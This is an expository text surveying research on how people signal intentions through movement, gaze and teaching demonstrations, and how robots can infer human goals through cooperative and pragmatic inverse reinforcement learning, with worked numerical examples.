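In *Human Sensorimotor Communication*, Pezzulo, Donnarumma and Dindo (2013) set out a theory of when such signals are worth sending. Their example is a volleyball player about to pass left or right while a team-mate tries to tell which. She has to signal with the same arm movement that plays the ball, rather than through a separate channel such as pointing. They assume that she cares about the success of the whole pass, not only her own part in it.

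The theory starts from her usual movements. For each goal there is a range of paths that her hand might take, some more likely than others. Write p(x | left) for the probability that her hand is at position x at a given moment when she is passing left, and p(x | right) for the same thing when she is passing right. The team-mate applies Bayes' rule to what he sees. To help him, she favours positions that are normal for a left pass and unusual for a right one:

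1. She considers a position from her usual range for a left pass.
2. She checks how typical that position would be of a right pass.
3. The more typical it would be, the more likely she is to reject it and consider another.

A weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how strict she is. The positions that survive form a new distribution, s:

s(x | left) ∝ p(x | left) × [1 − w × p(x | right) ÷ highest value of p(x | right)]

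When w is 0, the bracket equals 1 and she moves as usual. When w is 1, she never uses the position most typical of a right pass. Pezzulo and colleagues call the result dissimilation, because it makes the movement more different from its alternatives.

An invented example shows what this does over time. Suppose her hand normally varies around its average position with a standard deviation of 1 cm, right passes mirror left ones, and w is 1.

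| Moment | Usual average for a left pass | Average when signalling |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| Early in the movement | 1 cm to the left | 1.35 cm to the left |
| Late in the movement | 3 cm to the left | 3.00 cm to the left |

At the start, the two passes look the same, so moving to either side would be no more typical of one than of the other. Soon they begin to differ but still overlap, and the rule pushes her hand outwards. A team-mate who thinks both passes equally likely will be 88% sure of a left pass if he sees her hand at 1 cm, and 94% sure if he sees it at 1.35 cm. Later, her ordinary movement already shows which pass she is making, so the rule doesn't change it. Pezzulo and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated whole movements. After a brief opening in which nothing could help, the signalling path moved away from the usual one and then returned to it.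 A simulated watcher recognised the goal sooner from the signalling path.

She still has to choose w, and this is where the costs come in. In simplified form, she picks the value that makes this total smallest:

total cost = KL(s ‖ p) + R

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between her signalling movement and her usual one. This kind of measure rewarded Alice for sharing her goal, but here it represents the muscular effort of an awkward path and the difficulty of planning an unfamiliar one. The second term, R, is the penalty for leaving the team-mate in doubt. To estimate it, the player simulates the team-mate's reasoning, calculates P(left | her movement so far), and compares this probability with the threshold at which he would make up his mind. An S-shaped curve converts the comparison into a penalty, which is high while the probability is below the threshold and low once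 it is above.

This gives a second reason for signals to fade. Once the team-mate is past the threshold, R is already so low that a larger departure from the usual path can hardly reduce it. Every departure still adds to the first term, so the best choice is to stop signalling. Pezzulo and colleagues report that in their earlier work the informed partner stopped when the other became less uncertain.

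They also fitted the theory to the leaders' movements in the bottle-grasping task. The model reproduced the paths poorly without any signalling. With some signalling the error fell almost to zero, and the best fit came from letting w change during the movement. This fit is weaker support for the theory than it seems, because a weight that can take a new value at every moment will fit many curves, and the theory does not yet predict those values. The leaders may have exaggerated their movements less once they saw the follower moving confidently towards the right place. They may equally have stopped exaggerating near the end to avoid missing the bottle.

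With three possible targets, the right signal depends on which ones the partner is considering. If the partner is unsure whether a pass will go left or to the centre, the player must exaggerate the movement more, and for longer, than if the partner is deciding between left and right. A player who mistakenly thinks the partner has only left and right in mind will stop exaggerating too soon. The theory therefore predicts that people tailor their signals to the alternatives they think the watcher is considering. Pezzulo and colleagues had not tested this prediction when they published it.

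Their model assumes that both partners have the same expectations about how each movement normally looks. It also assumes that the effort of signalling is proportional to the departure from the usual path, and it leaves out muscles and joints. Estimating how much the partner would gain at each level of signalling takes the most computation, and the researchers do not know whether or how a brain could do this in the time available.

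### A pass or a feint

The volleyball player can use the same exaggerated lean to the left to mislead an opponent. The lean is a signal to her team-mate if she then passes left, and a feint if she passes right. In both cases she puts extra effort into an unusual movement to change what a watcher believes, but the feint is meant to create a false belief.

Feints have the same kinds of drawbacks as honest signals. Pezzulo and colleagues note that footballers who disguise a penalty kick sometimes miss the goal. Opponents also learn to see through feints, and studies reviewed by Vesper and Sevdalis show that expert handball, rugby and basketball players are better at working out what another player really intends. A player who wants the same lean to inform her team-mate and deceive an opponent needs the team-mate to know something extra, such as a rule agreed before the match that this lean means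 the opposite.

### Signal or side effect

People may move differently around others for reasons other than informing them. Roberts, Maiden and Lawrence (2021) point out in *Sequential aiming in pairs* that the demands of a partner's task can influence our own actions, and that seeing someone else move can alter our movements involuntarily. A leader who lifts her hand higher might simply be livelier, more careful or influenced by her partner's rhythm.

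The tapping experiments partly address this. Leaders in the partly hidden condition had a partner beside them and knew the target, yet they did not exaggerate, so a partner's presence alone cannot be the cause. Leaders who did exaggerate could not have picked up the pattern from the follower, because the extra height varied with the distance to the next target, which the follower did not know.

The study with the invented partner also tested people acting alone, and it gives mixed evidence for signalling. Students raised their hands higher in the cooperative version, although they believed that the partner could not see them and so could not learn anything from the height. The height also varied across the four keys in much the same way as when they worked alone. Zhang and colleagues attribute the extra height partly to a general effect of cooperating. Everyone did the solo version first,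 so practice or tiredness may have contributed too. A researcher who had measured only height, and only in the cooperative version, could easily have mistaken this side effect for a signal.

Holding times are harder to attribute to practice or excitement. On the distance keyboard, students alone held the farthest key for the shortest time, while students with someone to inform held it the longest, and neither practice nor excitement is likely to reverse the order. But these students were told to convey the target, so they show that people can devise a signal when asked. The leaders in the bottle-grasping experiment had no such instructions and still signalled. Together, the experiments are good evidence that people adjust at least some movements for a partner's sake, provided that the comparison is specific to the target and to what the partner can see or hear.

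### Eyes that give the gaze away

People tend to look at an object before they reach for it, so their eyes can reveal a goal before their hands do. Their gaze is visible unless they make an effort to hide it. Kobayashi and Kohshima (2001), in *Unique morphology of the human eye and its adaptive meaning*, compared the eyes of many primates and found that humans show an unusually large area of sclera, the outer coat of the eyeball, without the dark pigment common in other species. They suggested that a dark sclera helps an animal hide where it is looking, while a white one helps people show it.

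According to the cooperative eye hypothesis, visible eye whites evolved because readable gaze helped people to cooperate. A rival can also follow someone's gaze and get to food first, so visible eye whites would have been an advantage only if the people close enough to see them mostly shared that person's interests.

Tomasello, Hare and colleagues (2007) tested part of the idea in *Reliance on head versus eyes in the gaze following of great apes and human infants*. An experimenter faced an ape or an infant and turned his eyes, his head (with his eyes closed), both or neither towards the ceiling. The apes looked up mainly when his head moved, although his eyes had some influence. The infants relied almost entirely on his eyes. This shows that humans pay special attention to eyes from early in life, as the hypothesis predicts. It does not show that eye whites evolved to make gaze easier to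 follow, since infants could have come to rely on eyes that were already easy to read for some other reason.

Later comparisons have cast doubt on how unusual human eyes are. In *Scleral pigmentation leads to conspicuous, not cryptic, eye morphology in chimpanzees*, Perea-García, Kret and colleagues (2019) found about as much contrast between iris and sclera in chimpanzees and bonobos as in humans, though chimpanzees reverse the human pattern, with a pale iris against a dark surround. In *Ocular pigmentation in humans, great apes, and gibbons is not suggestive of communicative functions*, Caspar, Biggemann and colleagues (2021) examined 15 ape species, including humans. Contrary to the 2019 finding, they judged chimpanzee eyes to be inconspicuous, but they also found that eye colouring varied along a continuum that did not match how much each species communicates by gaze. They proposed that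 chance genetic change and sexual selection might explain the white sclera of humans.

*Experimental evidence that uniformly white sclera enhances the visibility of eye-gaze direction in humans and chimpanzees* (Kano, Kawaguchi and Yeow, 2022) tested directly whether viewers can read a gaze, which contrast in a photograph measures only indirectly. Both humans and chimpanzees judged the direction of human eyes more accurately than that of chimpanzee eyes, especially when the images were dark or small. They also did better with chimpanzee eyes when the researchers reversed the light and dark parts. The result also strengthens the 2007 experiment, because the apes in it saw human eyes, the more readable kind, and still followed the head.

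*The evolutionary drivers of primate scleral coloration* (Mearing, Burkart and colleagues, 2022) reports that non-human primates with darker sclerae tend to be less helpful to one another and more prone to lethal aggression. This correlation gives some support to the idea that rivals gain from hiding their gaze, but it cannot establish what caused what.

Good experimental evidence now supports the claim that white sclerae make gaze easier to read. The idea that they evolved because cooperation rewarded readable gaze is plausible but unproven, and evidence that other apes have conspicuous or variable eyes has weakened the original contrast between them and humans. Comparing living species may not settle the question, because the uniformly white eye typical of humans is a single case, and many other things about our ancestors also changed.

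## Teachers who show a task rather than just do it

The leaders in the tapping and bottle-grasping experiments had to reveal only where they were going next. A teacher wants the learner to gain something that will still be useful later, in other places and without the teacher. *Showing versus doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of cooking a chicken. Someone making dinner works quickly and keeps the raw meat away from the other food. The same cook might wash her hands slowly and in plain sight if a complete beginner is watching, so that the beginner notices that raw meat is a hazard. The washing still cleans her hands, but it also teaches a rule that applies to other meals.

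The beginner lacks the reward function, a rule that gives every situation a number for how good or bad it is. A single efficient performance may show the beginner little of this rule. A cook who doesn't touch salad after handling chicken may be avoiding it on purpose, or she may just not be making a salad.

### A model of showing

Ho and colleagues build their model in three steps:

1. A doer knows the reward function and usually picks efficient actions, as in Baker and colleagues' maze model.
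2. A watcher uses Bayes' rule to infer the reward function from the doer's path.
3. A shower imagines this watcher and favours the path that would make the watcher most confident of the true reward function.

The third step gives the showing equation:

P_showing(j | R) = P_observing(R | j)^α ÷ Σ P_observing(R | j′)^α

R is the true reward function, and j is a complete path, with every position and action from start to finish. P_observing(R | j) is the probability that the watcher would give to R after seeing j. The sum runs over the same quantity for every path j′ the teacher could take, so that the path probabilities total one. The exponent α sets how selective the teacher is. When α is 0, all paths are equally likely. When α is 1, she picks each path in proportion to the probability the watcher would give to R after seeing it. As α grows, she settles on the most informative path.

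The idea comes from earlier work on teaching concepts by example. Suppose a teacher wants to convey "even numbers" and can offer either {2, 2, 2} or {2, 18, 202}. Both sets fit the concept, and three random draws with replacement from a list of even numbers are equally likely to produce either. But a learner who saw {2, 2, 2} would probably conclude that the concept was "the number 2". Good examples have to rule out the other concepts the learner might have in mind.

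The same applies to paths. In a proof, Ho and colleagues use a grid three squares wide and two high. The walker starts in the middle of the bottom row and has to reach either X in the top left corner or Y in the top right. The walker can reach X in two steps by going left and then up, or up and then left. Someone just doing the task has no reason to prefer either route. But going up first is also a way to reach Y, so a walker heading for Y could go up and then end up in X with only one wrong step.

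As an invented example, suppose walkers heading for X take each route half the time, while walkers heading for Y reach X by mistake 5% of the time by going up first and 1% of the time by going left first. A watcher who sees the walker go up and then left is 0.5 ÷ 0.55 = 91% sure that the goal was X, compared with 0.5 ÷ 0.51 = 98% if the walker goes left and then up. A walker who is trying to show the goal goes left first 68% of the time when α is 10, and 82% of the time when α is 20.

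Unlike the theory of the volleyball pass, the showing equation has no term for effort. The model excludes very long paths and paths that a doer would almost never take, but within those limits it does not penalize longer paths. It therefore predicts loops, in which the shower makes a revealing move, steps back without suggesting anything false, and makes the move again.

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, added the missing trade-off. In this version, the watcher's belief changes with every step, and so does what the shower gains:

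showing reward = points from the step + κ × increase in the watcher's belief in the true reward function

The weight κ sets how much the teacher cares about teaching. If κ is 10, a step that loses 2 points is worth taking when it raises the watcher's belief by more than 20 percentage points. As with the volleyball pass, being clearer is no longer worth the lost points once the watcher is nearly certain.

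### What people change when they show

For their first experiment in 2016, Ho and colleagues recruited 60 people online and analysed results from 59. Each person moved around a grid with three possible goals and knew which one held the reward. People in the doing group earned a bonus for reaching it, while the showing group's bonus depended on how well a partner did after seeing their moves. When the reward was in the upper right, people could go right and then up, or up and then right. Going right first also fits a goal in the lower right corner, so the model predicts that people who are showing will go up first.

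For the two goals where the model predicted a difference, people showing the task took the more revealing path on an average of 1.82 out of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for people just doing it. Those showing the task still took the less revealing path on almost 40% of trials, perhaps because reaching the goal reveals its location anyway.

The model predicted no difference for the third goal, in the lower right corner, but people who were showing the task swerved on the way there more often than people who were just doing it (on 0.83 trials against 0.26). The grid allowed no diagonal moves, so a zigzag was the closest thing to a straight line to the goal. Ho and colleagues suggest that people may have swerved to signal that they were heading directly there.

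In the second experiment, the end of the path could not reveal the lesson. Fifty-eight people (of 60 recruited) crossed a grid of coloured tiles to reach a yellow goal. White tiles were always safe. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or make the player lose 2 points, so there were eight possible sets of rules. Everyone knew the rules for the current round. People in the showing group also knew that someone else would watch them and apply the lesson to a different grid, and that the watcher's points would count towards the demonstrator's bonus.

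People doing the task took efficient routes. Those showing it walked through several kinds of safe tile, stayed on safe coloured tiles when they could have used white ones, and looped back and forth where two safe colours met.

| | Doing | Showing |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of visits to coloured tiles, after the first | 82% | 87% |
| Average number of returns to an earlier position | 0.10 | 1.38 |

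Carelessness alone does not explain these differences. The teaching model fitted the showing group's behavior better than a model of an efficient walker did, even when the researchers made the efficient walker's actions more random.

The two groups won about the same number of points. Extra steps had no points penalty, so the only downside of showing the task was a few more key presses. Like the game in which leaders chose when to press a key, this experiment shows that people make their intentions readable when it takes little effort.

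The researchers also gave the paths to a standard learning algorithm, which looks for the reward function that makes an observed path most probable and doesn't account for teaching. It recovered the true values more accurately from paths meant to show the task than from paths meant only to do it, whether people or the model produced them. Ho and colleagues plot this gain but don't give a number for it in their text. Their later experiments measure how much human watchers gain.

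### What watchers learn

For the 2018 paper, new participants each watched one of the 464 recorded walks across the coloured tiles and judged whether each colour was safe. Half the walks came from the doing group and half from the showing group. The researchers told some watchers that their partner "knows that you are watching and is trying to show you" which colours were safe and dangerous. The other watchers did not get this message.

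The message encourages a watcher to be pragmatic, which means assuming that the demonstrator chose the actions in order to teach. A literal watcher assumes that the demonstrator was only doing the task. A pragmatic watcher can therefore also learn from what the demonstrator chose not to do.

Watching someone who was showing the task multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by about 1.5, while the message multiplied them by only 1.14. A watcher who would otherwise be right 75% of the time would be right about 82% of the time with the better path and about 77% with the message. The message affected confidence more than accuracy, raising watchers' confidence by 3.6 points on a 100-point scale, slightly more than the 3.3 points from the better path.

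Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, report this experiment again alongside a new one about cause and effect. Eighty people crossed a grid, losing 1 point for each step and 10 for each red tile. Green tiles let them jump over the next tile three times in four in rounds with strong jumps, and one time in four in rounds with weak jumps. People in the showing group also won or lost 50 points depending on whether a partner could tell which kind of jump it was.

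If a teacher thinks her partner only counts successful jumps, she should jump often but only where it is safe. If she thinks he reasons about her intentions, she can also jump at a risky red tile. Normally, only someone who expects to clear the tile would try this, so even a failed attempt is evidence of strong jumps. People who were showing the task jumped more than people who were just doing it, and more of their jumps were risky. This suggests they were counting on the watcher to reason about what they were trying to do.

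Here teaching put points at risk. A strong jump at a red tile fails a quarter of the time and loses 2.5 points on average. The gap between winning and losing 50 points is 100, so the risk was worth taking if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 2.5 percentage points. When 320 new people watched the recordings, their odds of answering correctly were more than twice as high for paths meant to show the task as for paths that simply did it. Telling watchers that their partner was teaching made no difference this time. Ho and colleagues think this may be because there were only two possible answers, which left little room for interpretation.

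### When a detour looks like a preference

A detour meant to teach can mislead a watcher who takes it for an efficient route. For example, a teacher might walk back and forth over orange tiles, which are worth no points, to show that they are safe. A watcher who thinks the teacher is just trying to collect points may conclude that the tiles are worth points.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the watcher starts 90% sure orange tiles are worth nothing. He thinks a doer would loop over worthless tiles 1% of the time and over valuable ones 30% of the time. After seeing the loop, he compares 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 with 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 and becomes 77% sure the tiles are valuable. A pragmatic watcher who starts with the same belief and sees the same path might expect a teacher to loop over safe but worthless tiles 30% of the time and over valuable ones 50% of the time. He compares 0.3 × 0.9 =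 0.27 with 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and ends up 84% sure the tiles are worth nothing.

The coloured-tile experiments could not produce this mistake. Human watchers had to choose between "safe" and "dangerous", so nobody could answer that a colour was worth collecting. The researchers also prevented the learning algorithm from giving any tile except the goal a positive value. Their finding that an ordinary algorithm learns better from showing than from doing therefore depends on ruling out the most natural misreading in advance. A robot that learned from people's demonstrations without this restriction could conclude that people value something they did only to teach it.

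A literal watcher may also dismiss the detour as a slip and learn nothing from it. A pragmatic watcher could make the opposite error and read a lesson into something a doer did by chance. In the experiments, however, telling people that the walker was teaching did not measurably hurt their performance when the walker had only been doing the task.

The teacher in the 2016 model assumes that the learner reasons literally and considers a known set of reward functions. Wang and colleagues count it among the models that use only a few steps of reasoning and that a wrong estimate of the learner can easily disrupt. Explaining the lesson in words may help, but language also depends on common ground. *Show or Tell?* (2020) compared demonstration with language in a cooperative teaching game where teacher and learner sometimes perceived things differently. The mismatch harmed teaching by language more,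 though demonstrations were less likely to convey fine distinctions.

### Marking a lesson as a lesson

Teachers can prevent some misreadings by making it clear that they are teaching. The path they take may already suggest this. Ho and colleagues modeled a watcher who starts out unsure whether the demonstrator means to inform anyone, and ran the model on the recorded walks. The model assigned a higher probability of deliberate teaching to paths people took to show the task than to paths they took just to do it. In these experiments, though, the researchers had asked people to teach, and they couldn't make eye contact with the watcher or speak.

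Parents provide better evidence because they change how they act around infants without being told to. According to *How infant‐directed actions enhance infants’ attention, learning, and exploration*, parents who are showing an infant how to use a new toy change the size and speed of their movements, how often they repeat an action, how often they pass the toy back and forth, and how long they demonstrate its effect. Psychologists call this motionese, a term that Brand, Baldwin and Ashburn used in 2002. Infants prefer to watch these exaggerated actions and learn from them more easily, even though they differ from the action to be learned.

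At least some of the exaggeration depends on what there is to learn, so it is not all liveliness. In *Repetition in infant-directed action depends on the goal structure of the object* (2009), 39 mothers demonstrated six objects to their infants. The mothers were more likely to repeat a whole series of actions with the three objects that needed steps in the right order to produce a result. Adults do something similar when they teach each other. Vesper and Sevdalis describe people teaching a musical sequence who exaggerated the height and speed of their movements, which showed the observer where each movement was going.

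Motionese is harder to define than infant-directed speech. Rohlfing (2022) complains that researchers have characterised it only vaguely, as exaggerated and repetitive gestures. The two also occur together, so a study that measured only movement could attribute the effects of speech to movement. Schreiner (2020), in *Infant-Directed Speech Facilitates Action Learning*, reports that mothers' speech predicted how well infants learned an action even after controlling for the mothers' movements. Faces help as well, since parents often use a positive expression to mark where one action ends and another begins, according to *InCHORRRuS*.

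Csibra and Gergely propose in their theory of natural pedagogy that infants are ready to receive such signals. Mattos and Hinzen (2015), in *The linguistic roots of natural pedagogy*, break the theory into three parts. Infants notice signals that someone is addressing them, expect that person to refer to something, and tend to treat what they learn as true of a whole kind of object. An infant who learns that a particular cup has a lid should therefore expect other cups of that kind to have one. *Meaning as mentalization* lists three such signals for which there is evidence by about four or five months: eye contact, responding to the infant in turn, and the special way adults speak to infants.

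The third part of the theory is the most important for teaching, and Butler and Markman tested it in 2012 with children aged three and four. As Ho and colleagues describe the experiment, an experimenter who was tidying up let a wooden block touch some paper clips, which stuck to it. For some children he seemed to drop the block and said "Oops!" For others he placed it deliberately without engaging the child, and for a third group he first said "Look, watch this". The children then played with similar blocks that were not magnetic. The four-year-olds who had heard "Look, watch this" explored these blocks more and tried more often to pick up paper clips with them. Placing the block deliberately without engaging the child had no more effect than seeming to drop it. The three-year-olds did not show this pattern.

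In 2015, Hernik and Csibra showed infants videos of an upturned flower pot that seemed to peel a banana. If the demonstrator had addressed them, the infants later looked longer whenever the pot appeared to do the opposite. If the demonstrator had not, they looked longer only on the first test trials. The same researchers found the same difference in a further, modified study.

Evidence from another well-known task is less consistent. *Social cognition*, a 2008 review, describes infants who learned to turn on a light by touching it with their head when the demonstrator first made eye contact, and says that hardly any did so otherwise. In a 2013 experiment by Király, Csibra and Gergely, addressing the infants made no significant difference overall, but it changed how sensitive they were to the demonstrator's reasons. Infants whom the demonstrator had addressed copied the head movement more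 often when her hands were free than when she was using them to hold a blanket. Someone with free hands has chosen to use her head, which suggests that the head matters. Infants she had not addressed made no detectable distinction between the two situations.

Ho and colleagues built models that treat children who were addressed as pragmatic watchers and the others as literal ones. The models reproduced the main patterns of all three experiments. Ho and colleagues already knew the results when they built the models, so the match shows that their explanation can account for the results but doesn't rule out others.

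A simpler explanation is that eye contact and speech make infants pay attention. Szufnarowska, Rohlfing and colleagues (2014) tested this with six-month-olds in *Is ostension any more than attention?*. The infants followed an adult's gaze to an object if she had first looked them in the eye, or had looked down and shivered, but not if she had only looked down. The researchers conclude that a central claim of natural pedagogy is false. *The cultural evolution of teaching* endorses a wider criticism by the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, who finds the evidence for the theory unsound. For instance, infants attend to eye contact but do not consistently prefer a direct gaze to an averted one.

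The shivering experiment is strong evidence that infants can follow a gaze without any sign of being taught, but it did not test whether they treat what they see as a general lesson. The magnetic block experiment comes closer to testing that, although "Look, watch this" could also have made the children watch more closely. "Oops!" also grabs attention, but it did not have the same effect.

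## A person teaching a robot its objective

A household robot usually starts work without knowing exactly what its owner wants. The owner knows, and the robot has to work it out from what she does. For this, engineers often use inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for the reward function that best explains someone's behaviour.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find two flaws in having a robot watch a person and copy her reward function. If she makes coffee every morning, the robot would learn to get coffee for itself, when it should help her get some. The usual method also assumes that she acts efficiently, as if nobody were watching. She would teach the robot more by showing it where she keeps the spare coffee and what to do if the pot stays on the hotplate too long.

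They propose treating the problem as a common-payoff game between a human and a robot. The game consists of:

- the states the world can be in, and the actions open to each player
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions
- the possible values of θ, which describes what the human wants
- a reward function that pays both players the same amount, depending on θ, the state and their actions
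- the starting probabilities of each state and each θ, which both players know
- a discount factor, which can make later rewards count for less

At the start, the human learns θ and the robot does not. In every round, both see the state, choose an action and see what the other did. No rule rewards teaching or learning, but both can help because a robot that knows θ earns more reward for the two of them.

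Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to a problem with one decision-maker, whose best choices depend only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ. This problem is still hard, but much easier to solve than most games with hidden information. The reduction assumes that the players can agree on their strategies before the human learns θ, which a robot and its owner can't do.

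### Paperclips and staples

In the paper's example, each player acts once. The human makes two items, which can be paperclips, staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and both players receive

reward = θ × paperclips + (1 − θ) × staples

A human who acted as if she were alone would make two of whichever item she preferred, and one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. If a robot that expects this sees two staples, it concludes that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25. Its best choice is then to make 90 staples, worth 67.5 on average, instead of the mixed batch, worth 50. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes the mixed batch.

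Now suppose that θ is 0.49, so the human very slightly prefers staples.

| Human makes | Worth | Robot makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

By making one of each, she gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. This is worthwhile when 51 is more than 92 × (1 − θ), or when θ is above 41/92, about 0.45. By the same reasoning for paperclips, it stops being worthwhile when θ is above 51/92, about 0.55. The robot has no reason to change its responses when she follows this rule. One of each still means an average θ of 0.5, and two staples now mean an average of 0.22, so making 90 staples is still the robot's best reply to two staples.

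The example proves that acting as if alone is not always the best way to teach, even when the robot expects exactly that behaviour. The gain from teaching is small in this example, though. The human departs from her solo choice for only about 11% of the possible values of θ, and the average total across all values of θ rises from 69 to about 69.3.

### Expert and instructive demonstrations

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for a larger effect in a simulated navigation task. A robot on a grid had to learn which areas were worth being in. In the first half of each game, a simulated human steered the robot, starting from the middle of the map. In the second half, the robot started at a random position and acted on what it had learned.

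An expert demonstrator simply collected as much reward as possible. An instructive one chose the path with the highest value of

θ·φ(path) − η × ‖φ_θ − φ(path)‖²

Here φ(path) records how much of each feature of the map the path passes through, and φ_θ is what the robot would expect on average from someone with these preferences. The first term is the reward the path collects. The second penalizes misleading the robot about the preferences, and η sets its weight. On one map with two good areas, the instructive demonstrator visited both, while the expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little from the expert beyond the location of the best spot.

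The researchers repeated the comparison with 500 random sets of preferences, using maps with 3 features and maps with 10. The robot lost less reward after instructive demonstrations, and its estimate of the preferences was more accurate on two other measures. But the demonstrator was a program that knew how the robot learned, so the experiment shows how useful good teaching could be but doesn't test whether people teach this way.

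In a follow-up, the robot did best when it expected the teacher to be fairly efficient but not perfect. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from the teacher's path. One that expects perfection can't distinguish between the many sets of preferences that lead to the same best path, so the teacher can't signal which set is hers.

### A robot that expects to be taught

The robot in these examples still reads the human literally, as if she were not teaching. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, designed a pragmatic one instead. They also dropped the assumption that she is perfectly rational. In each round:

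1. The robot takes the action that seems best for the team, given its current belief about θ.
2. The human sees this and chooses her own action, taking into account what the robot will conclude from it.
3. The robot updates its belief, knowing that she took this into account.

The third step uses Bayes' rule. For the second, the model assumes that

P(human's action | θ) ∝ exp(β × Q)

Q is how well the team can expect to do if she takes that action, and β is how reliably she picks the best action. Q depends on how the robot will interpret the action, and the robot's interpretation depends on how likely she would be to take it for each θ. Fisac and colleagues solve this circular problem by working backwards from the end of the task. At every step, they look for a way for her to act and a way for the robot to interpret her actions that are consistent with each other.

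The human in this model informs the robot only as far as this helps the team, unlike the demonstrator in the showing equation, for whom teaching is itself the goal.

In the researchers' example, a human in a kitchen wants soup, but the robot starts out believing that she wants salad. Both dishes need chopped tomatoes and toasted bread. Soup also needs the tomatoes puréed, and salad needs chopped spinach. Either player can chop, but only the robot can purée or toast. The human therefore can't finish the soup alone, and she waits on her second turn.

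The robot can learn from her waiting. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that it starts out 80% sure she wants salad. A literal robot assumes that she acts as if it already knew the recipe, so she might leave the next job to it whichever dish she wanted. If waiting is equally likely for both dishes, the robot learns nothing and stays 80% sure of salad. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach to make this clear. If she would wait only 5% of the time when she wants salad but 80% of the time when she wants soup, the robot compares 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 for salad with 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for soup and becomes 80% sure of soup.

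In the simulation, the human took the same actions with both robots, but only the pragmatic one inferred that she wanted soup. Fisac and colleagues then tried four recipes, with a robot that started by assigning each the same probability.

| How reliably the human picks the best action | Dishes completed: literal robot, human acting as if alone | Dishes completed: pragmatic robot, human who takes its beliefs into account |
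|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Always | 71% | 100% |

The pragmatic robot's team did far better unless the human was very erratic. But these figures don't show how much of the gain came from the robot, because the human's behaviour also differs between the two columns. The simulated human also followed exactly the model the robot assumed.

Even two players who reason this way may fail to understand each other. Fisac and colleagues describe a human who can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Pressing blue for the blue object seems natural, but pressing blue for the red one works just as well if both players expect it. The robot therefore also needs to know which convention a person would find obvious, as in Schelling's puzzles.

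### When the robot is wrong about the teacher

A pragmatic robot can go wrong if the person isn't trying to teach. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, argue that a robot often can't tell, so designers should ask whether it does less harm to have a literal robot watching someone who is teaching or a pragmatic robot watching someone who isn't.

In their example, a robot knows it may use the pavement and has to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a person who isn't teaching is equally likely to take either route, while a person who is teaching always takes the grass. If the grass isn't allowed, both take the pavement. A pragmatic robot that sees someone on the pavement is therefore certain that the grass is forbidden.

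To compare the mistakes, suppose that grass is allowed in 80% of gardens and that the robot knows this. When a literal robot sees someone take the pavement, it compares 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for "allowed" with 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 for "forbidden" and still guesses that the grass is allowed. It makes the same guess whichever route it sees and is right 80% of the time. A pragmatic robot is always right about a teacher, but with anyone else it is wrong when the person takes the pavement even though the grass is allowed, which happens 40% of the time.

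| Share of correct guesses | Person who is teaching | Person who isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic robot | 100% | 60% |
| Literal robot | 80% | 80% |

Milli and Dragan prove that the four combinations have the same order in every common-payoff game, although some may tie. The proof has three steps:

1. The pragmatic robot makes the best possible response to a teacher, so it does at least as well with her as the literal robot does.
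2. The teacher has adapted her behaviour to a literal robot, so the two of them do at least as well as that robot and someone who isn't teaching.
3. The literal robot makes the best possible response to someone who isn't teaching, so the pragmatic robot can't do better with that person.

The second step explains why it is safer for a robot to wrongly assume that a person isn't teaching than to wrongly assume that she is. A literal robot has the wrong model of a teacher, but she has chosen her actions with a literal learner in mind. When a pragmatic robot meets someone who isn't teaching, neither has adapted to the other.

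In the garden example, the pragmatic robot is right more often than the literal one if over half the people it meets are teaching, so the proof doesn't mean that every robot should be literal. A designer needs to know how many people teach and how closely their teaching matches the robot's model of it.

### The evidence from human teachers

Milli and Dragan tested the robots on the walks across coloured tiles that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people. Each robot had to work out which of the eight sets of rules applied. The pragmatic robot used the teaching model that Ho and colleagues had fitted to these walks.

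As the theory predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were showing it. The theory also predicts that the pragmatic robot should do best with people who were showing the task, but with these people it was slightly less accurate than the literal robot, a difference that was not statistically significant. The pragmatic robot did better than the literal one with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, so its failure to do better with real people came from how they differed from the model.

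One difference is that people who are asked to teach don't always do so. The teaching model fit only 70% of the people in the showing group better than the literal model did, while the literal model was the better fit for about 90% of those in the doing group. When simulated teachers followed the teaching model only 70% of the time, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, and the literal robot's hardly changed. That drop of about ten percentage points would still have left the pragmatic robot ahead, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways, which Milli and Dragan did not identify.

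A model that mixed teaching and ordinary behaviour predicted people's moves much better than a model of either alone, but giving it to the pragmatic robot didn't make the robot more accurate. Milli and Dragan point out that a model can be better at predicting actions from goals and still be worse at inferring goals from actions.

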